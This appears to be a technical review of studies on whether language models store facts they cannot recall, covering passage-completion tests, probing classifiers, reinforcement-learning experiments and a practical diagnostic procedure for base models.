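Suppose a passage describes Toledo as the southernmost district of Belize and continues, "Its capital is the coastal town of". A model that has not stored which town is the capital could still write "Punta Gorda" because it knows that Punta Gorda is a coastal town in southern Belize.

Calderon and colleagues took precautions against such guesses. The answer never appears earlier in the passage, and they instructed Gemini to reject easy cases, such as asking for the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Their results with stricter cut-offs also help, because an unsupported guess is unlikely to be right eight times out of eight, although a well-supported guess could be.

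Gemini judged which answers were guessable, and the researchers don't report how often a model completes a passage about a fact it can't have stored. The 1B model succeeded on only 14 percent of facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious, but a stronger model has more background knowledge to guess from. Passages about events after a model's training cutoff would be a better control. WikiProfile already contains at least one fairly recent fact, the loan of a fossil to a museum in December 2024. Guessing would have to be very common to overturn the main result, since GPT-5 encoded about a third of the facts without being able to recall them directly.

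The choice of Wikipedia is a more serious limit on how widely the percentages apply. Calderon and colleagues chose it because developers almost certainly train on it. Many of its facts also appear elsewhere on the web. A 95 percent encoding rate would be surprising for a hospital's internal guidelines. The researchers restrict their claim to their own benchmark and offer their method for building similar ones from other texts.

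All 13 models had also been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training may have made some facts harder to recall than they were in the base models, but practice with questions may have made others easier. The study doesn't include any base models, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Flawed questions could also be mistaken for recall failures, because a passage can clarify a vague question. The researchers reviewed the 237 facts for which the four strongest models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three more errors, too few to explain much of the gap.

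### Facts that researchers put there themselves

The surest way to know that a model has stored a fact is to teach it one that exists nowhere else. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by teaching Pythia-410M, a small open base model, the capitals of fictional countries. They first trained one copy of the model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and another copy on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and "Capital of A: B." Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy correctly completed various prompts about the new facts.

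| Prompt | Trained earlier on statements only (%) | Trained earlier on five forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The copy trained only on statements had learned the new facts almost perfectly, but it scored zero on the list form, "- Capital of X:", so a tester using that form would have concluded that it knew none of them. Training four times as long on the statements left the score at zero. More epochs can therefore fail to improve a test score even when the model already has the facts it needs.

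The end of the prompt mattered most. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, ending the list prompt in "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only copy's score on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 percent. An unrelated passage before the prompt made no difference, so a Wikipedia passage presumably helps because of its subject or wording. Even when the earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital, it still helped. The score on the list form was 64 percent, so the model had learned a way of retrieving facts that didn't depend on the facts themselves.

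An ordinary base model has seen many kinds of questions in pretraining and should rarely fail this completely, but the test format can still matter in larger models. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, 100 of them from pretraining. They tested each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering a question, multiple choice and judging a statement. If all the formats drew on one stored copy of a fact, a model that could give the fact in one format should also give it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9 percent of the cases they could test, the model failed to do this by the expected checkpoint. Success in multiple choice or in judging statements was an especially poor sign that the model could also produce the fact.

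Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts partly by format. If so, a fact can be encoded in different ways, and a model that completes a Wikipedia passage may have stored the fact in a form that a question can't use. Distinguishing this from missing knowledge would still be useful, but the distinction would be less sharp than if the model had fully stored the fact and only failed to retrieve it.

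### Adding a passage to a base-model probe

The encoding test suits base models well, since continuing a text is what they learned to do. A tester could add it to the zero-shot probe as follows, again using the Toledo item:

1. Ask the plain question several times. If the base model reliably answers "Punta Gorda", stop.
2. If it doesn't, have it complete the short statement "The capital of Toledo District is".
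3. If that fails too, find passages that state the fact and cut each one just before the answer. Reject any passage that mentions Punta Gorda earlier. The roughly 20 documents that Xue and colleagues retrieved for each unknown entity could supply the passages.
4. Sample several continuations of each passage, or read the probability of the answer directly.
5. Repeat the test with the district's name replaced by an invented one. If the model still writes "Punta Gorda", the rest of the passage gives the answer away.

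The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result.

| Plain question | Statement or passage | Control with the invented name | Likely interpretation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Not needed | Not needed | The base model knows the fact | Look for a fault in the training |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Recall failure | Fine-tune on more varied wordings of the question |
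| Wrong | Right | Right | The text allows a guess | Use other passages |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | Missing knowledge or a firm wrong belief | Check for a preferred wrong answer, then add documents |

Each extra passage gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so the tester should run the control on every passage and compare the success rates. A failure is also more informative if the model trained on the passage, which the tester can check for OLMo models by searching their open training data.

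This test would probably find a smaller share of recall failures among Xue and colleagues' unlearned items than the 53 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Those items were still answered incorrectly after fine-tuning, which often makes stored facts easier to recall, so many of the recall failures should already have disappeared. The remaining ones would be worth finding, because the developer could address them by rewording the training items, without a second round of pretraining.

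## Facts that never appear in repeated samples

A tester with a strict cut-off records a fact as missing after the model gives ten wrong answers in a row. More samples might produce the right answer, but for some questions even a thousand don't. Two studies tested whether a model can hold a fact that it never produces. One looked for signs of the fact in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads text. The other trained the model on different facts and checked whether it then gave the missing answers.

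Both studies tested instruction-tuned models, so they provide only indirect evidence about base models. A base model has had less training in answering bare questions, so repeated wrong answers from it are probably weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from the problem that any single answer depends on the wording of the question and on luck in sampling. (Gekhman also led the SliCK study.) They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A scoring function S uses the model to give each possible answer a number. For a question q, the model's knowledge is the fraction of pairs that S puts in the right order:

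K(q; S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)],

where Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b, and the sum runs over these pairs. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

External scoring functions use only the probabilities that the model outputs, while internal ones may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

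average K (internal) > highest average K (any external function) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of the answer given the question, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct. Their internal score came from a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. Such classifiers are often called "probes", but they are unrelated to zero-shot probes.

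They applied this to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions, from EntityQuestions, asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because those answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. The researchers excluded questions about capitals because there are few enough capitals to guess from. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and a larger model judged which were correct. If the reference answer was not among the collected answers, they added it.

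One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to a BMW engine's. The table shows Gemma's scores for the candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
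| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs, and only the classifier ranked the right answer higher in all eight. The example illustrates the measure well but is weaker as evidence of hidden knowledge, because the question contains the word "Volvo" and a classifier that favored repeated words would have produced the same ranking. K also depends only on the order of the answers, and the classifier gave even its top answer a probability below one half.

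### What a thousand samples missed

The classifier beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, as would separate a K of 0.7 from one of 0.5, and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score every time, so all three models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

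In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never sampled it. Some of these cases may resemble the Volvo question, where Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" but did write "Volvo", which also counts as correct. Gekhman and colleagues therefore did a second count of only the cases where the model had sampled no correct answer in any form and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. These made up 7.2 percent of all questions, or about one in eight of those where every sampled answer was wrong.

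The classifier did not single out the right answer for the other seven in eight facts. Many of those facts are probably missing from the model, but the study can't establish that, because a better classifier might have found more of them. The researchers wanted to show that hidden knowledge exists, and one successful classifier is enough to show that.

### What the classifier could have learned by itself

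A classifier trained on a model's activations can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations, and then to reproduce labels they had randomly assigned to words. A linear classifier scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its success on the real task was poor evidence of what the activations contained. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier and filtered its training questions to exclude the test facts, so plain memorization is an unlikely explanation for its success.

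They trained the classifier on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's greedy answer as the right example and an answer sampled at a temperature of 2 as the wrong one. They included only questions the model could answer so that the classifier would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a mixture, it might have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones instead. The classifier could still have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability, but that preference would have counted against the answers that the model never sampled.

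A more serious concern is that the classifier could do well partly by giving higher scores to clean, well-formed names. Every correct example in training matched the Wikidata label exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd names and stray text. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test lists also came straight from Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to add a wrong but well-formed name to each list, such as the spouse of some other person, and count how often the classifier ranks it first.

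Their accuracy figures suggest how large the problem could be. Greedy answers were right for 21.2 percent of questions, and choosing the classifier's top-scoring answer from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. The samples included a right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, so the classifier chose a right answer in just over half of those cases. When the researchers added the unsampled reference answers, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. If all of that gain came from questions with no right answer among the samples, the classifier chose the added answer about 15 percent of the time. That is much less often than a strong bias toward Wikidata's spelling would produce, but much more often than chance, since the counts given for the spouse questions suggest more than 200 distinct candidates per question. A weak preference for clean names, combined with some real knowledge, would fit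 these figures as well as real knowledge alone.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write logical conclusions and tried to predict which were right. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, worked at least as well as a classifier on the activations. The result may not carry over to short factual answers, because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easier to spot than a wrong surname. Still, surface form is worth testing, and a baseline of this kind would be easy to add.

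In a second task, Villuri and colleagues showed that a model can appear to know nothing because it is biased toward one answer. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had to say whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although only half did. But its probabilities for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89 percent of the time. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using the activations. The base version of the model had nearly the same bias, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had almost none and was right 91 percent of the time. This is the most direct evidence here about base models, though it concerns logic rather than facts. The bias can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question, and raising all their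 scores equally doesn't change their order.

Comparing answers to the same question also prevents a classifier from succeeding by detecting how hard the question is, as many other classifiers can. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, probably because the same questions are often hard for different models. On factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent. Gekhman and colleagues could use the same control by training their classifier on the activations of a model too small to hold the facts. If that classifier still ranked the unsampled answers first, the ranking would be due to the answers' form or general plausibility.

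### Does recognizing an answer count as knowing it?

Even a perfect classifier would show only that the model responds differently to the right answer once someone has supplied it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person can't produce the word but recognizes it at once. One argument for calling this knowledge is that the model must have stored something about the subject if it can pick out one name from hundreds to which it assigned higher probabilities. The wrong candidates are also harder to rule out than the distractors in most multiple-choice tests, because the model generated them itself.

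The main objection is that a model might succeed by elimination, as in multiple choice. It could rank Punta Gorda first for Toledo District only because it links the other candidates with other parts of Belize. Gekhman and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies, which asked classifiers to judge single statements. They argue that ranking all the candidates for one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact. That is reasonable for questions about spouses and authors, where a model would have to rule out many names, but less so for questions with only a few plausible answers.

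For a developer diagnosing a model, it matters more whether recognition predicts how the model responds to training than whether "hidden" facts count as known. A training item supplies the answer, so a model that already recognizes it might need only a few exposures, while a model with no trace of the fact might need many. Gekhman and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on the hidden facts, which would show whether those facts are easier to teach than ones the classifier also missed.

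Failing a recognition test doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact, either. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes classifiers that could identify both the right option and the model's chosen option from its activations, and the two often differed. A base model that always picks Belmopan from a list might therefore still have some information in its activations that points to Punta Gorda, though the same doubts about what the classifier has learned apply here.

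### Training on some facts and testing others

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. If training on one set of facts leads the model to produce other facts that it could not give before, the training data can't have supplied them.

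For each training question, the model sampled five short answers without reasoning. A larger model gave each answer a reward r of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The method then computes each answer's advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the five) / (standard deviation of the five rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and one answer in five is right, the average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training on that question doesn't make any of the answers more or less likely.

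The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on four sets of questions, and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the reference answers. The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
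|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 55.9 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions (web queries) | 24.8 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 20.5 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA (very hard questions) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning added about 14 points, while fine-tuning added little more than one. Yang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models quickly memorized the training answers without improving on other questions. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is a poor way to improve recall in general, but in their PopQA results it achieved most of the gain, and nearly all of it for Qwen.

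Part of the measured improvement came from answers that were easier to grade. The researchers checked the judge against human annotators on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The judge accepted 45 answers from before and 59 from after, a gain of 14 points, while the humans accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The samples are small, but the judge never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, so the gain is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

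### Which failures the training repaired

Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then took the questions that the model's greedy answer had first got wrong and counted how many the model got right after reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table use the success rates from before training to give the chance that a short test would show only failures. The calculation treats the rate in the 128 samples as the true rate, except in the first row, where it assumes the true rate is at most about 2.3 percent, the upper limit after 128 failures.

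| Right answers among 128 earlier samples | Repaired by reinforcement learning | Chance of 5 failures in 5 | Chance of 10 failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% | at least 89% | at least 79% |
| 9–16 | about 52% | 51–69% | 26–48% |
| 65 or more | about 84% | at most 3% | under 0.1% |

The middle row is the biggest problem for a strict cut-off. A model that gives the right answer about once in ten tries will often fail ten times in a row, yet training on unrelated facts made the right answer the greedy answer in about half of these cases. The last row looks odd because a model that is right in more than half of its samples should rarely have a wrong greedy answer. This can happen when several phrasings of the right answer split the probability, or when the judge rejects the greedy answer's phrasing.

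Yang and colleagues also compared the models with up to 256 samples per question. After training, one or two samples often did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but the gap between the trained and untrained models was much smaller at 256 samples. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly takes facts the model already had but rarely produced and makes them its most likely outputs. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar result for deciding which questions to answer. A model trained with an answer key made this choice about as well as the untrained model could by taking a vote over 32 samples.

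Training only on questions with no right answer in 128 samples, about 18 percent of the training data, gave 83 percent of the full gain. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily, so some right answers turned up during training. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 right answers gave 70 percent of the gain, and training only on those with 65 or more gave 31 percent. The three shares add up to well over 100 percent, so the models learned much the same thing from each set. The gain therefore seems to come more from a general change in how the models answer than from anything about particular facts.

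### Hidden facts or better guesses?

That general change could be better guessing. The reward never penalized a wrong answer more than a refusal, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that training for accuracy alone tends to reward guessing. To discourage guessing, the Beam model's developers gave a reward of 0.5 for declining to answer, so that answering earns a higher expected reward only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Yang and colleagues also kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question if the two questions were about different subjects, so training could have taught the models which answers are common.

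Guessing undermines the comparison at 256 samples. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling with guessing from a list of the most frequent answers in the training data. On EntityQuestions, with enough tries, guessing from the list answered more questions correctly than sampling from the models did, even though the guesses depended only on the question's type. Natural Questions has more varied answers, but Yona and colleagues point out that some are still easy to guess. A model asked which land mammal has the longest tail will eventually name the giraffe if it keeps naming land mammals. So when an untrained model catches up after 256 tries, it may have known the answers or merely guessed them. Comparing it with a list of 256 common answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

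Guessing is a less plausible explanation when the untrained model failed in all 128 samples and the trained model then answered correctly, because the trained model has only one try. If the answer were common enough to guess, the untrained model would often have produced it in 128 samples. This argument is weaker if the untrained model kept repeating the same few wrong names, as a confident model would.

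Supervised fine-tuning is a better test, because it exposed the models to the same training answers and so should have taught them which ones are common. It hardly helped on Natural Questions. Gains from reinforcement learning also carried over between datasets with different subjects and styles of question. Common answers therefore can't explain most of the improvement on Natural Questions, though they might on PopQA, where fine-tuning did almost as well. But these results are averages over all questions, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the zero-success questions the fine-tuned models repaired. If that figure were also 6 to 13 percent, the repairs would mean little, because any retraining changes some wrong answers, including a few to the right one.

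Some of the repairs may reflect grading errors rather than hidden knowledge or guessing. In the human check, the judge rejected 11 of the 56 right answers from before training, but only 5 of the 64 from after it. If a model always phrased a right answer in a way the judge rejected, it would score 0 out of 128, then seem to recover a lost fact when its phrasing changed.

The SimpleQA result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that models hold many facts they never produce. The models failed on more than 95 percent of its questions, so repairing 6 percent of those failures would have raised their scores by almost 6 points, but they did not improve at all. Yang and colleagues blame the scarcity of right answers during training, which leaves little to reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, gained little on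 SimpleQA either. Models of this size probably lack most of those facts. A model that was guessing would also do badly on SimpleQA, so the result doesn't show what happened on the other tests.

Two further checks could largely settle whether the repaired facts were hidden or guessed. Questions about events after the models' training cutoff would measure guessing directly, since any repaired answer would have to be a guess. For OLMo 2, the researchers could also search the open training data for the repaired facts. A fact was probably hidden if it occurs in hundreds of documents and probably guessed if it occurs in none. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of model knowledge, whether they examine outputs or activations, for rarely checking what the model saw in training.

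### Labeling a fact missing after five or ten failures

In the ranking study, about one in eight of the facts that never appeared in 1,000 samples showed signs of being stored, though some of those signs may come from the form of the answers. A developer who treated all such facts as missing might therefore be right most of the time. Ten failures are weaker evidence, because about 29 percent of the questions that the three models first got wrong had a right answer somewhere in the 1,000 samples. A ten-sample rule would label most of those with very low success rates as missing, along with the facts that never appear.

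The reinforcement learning study is stronger evidence against relying on a short test, because its clearest result does not depend on the disputed cases. The model could produce some facts, but not reliably, giving them in 9 to 16 of 128 tries. About half of these became its greedy answers without any text that stated them. Five samples would miss such a fact more often than not.

With an open base model, a tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by computing the probability of "Punta Gorda" directly instead of waiting for it to appear. Ten samples can't distinguish a probability of one in a hundred from one in a billion, but this calculation can. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that right answers are often among a model's most probable candidates even when it gives a wrong answer. Some names are improbable in any context, so the tester needs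 a comparison, such as how much the probability of "Punta Gorda" falls when another district replaces Toledo in the question. A large fall suggests that the base model links Punta Gorda to Toledo, even if it rarely produces the answer.

A developer can also borrow the design of the reinforcement learning study without using reinforcement learning. The developer would hold back a random half of the items that the base model failed, fine-tune on everything else, and then ask the held-back questions. The new data did not supply the answers to these questions, so any that the model now answers correctly are facts it already had, apart from lucky guesses and answers shared with other items. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores much less than reinforcement learning did on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so this test would probably miss many hidden facts. But it would find some of the facts that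 a ten-sample rule wrongly marks as missing, before anyone gathered documents to teach them.
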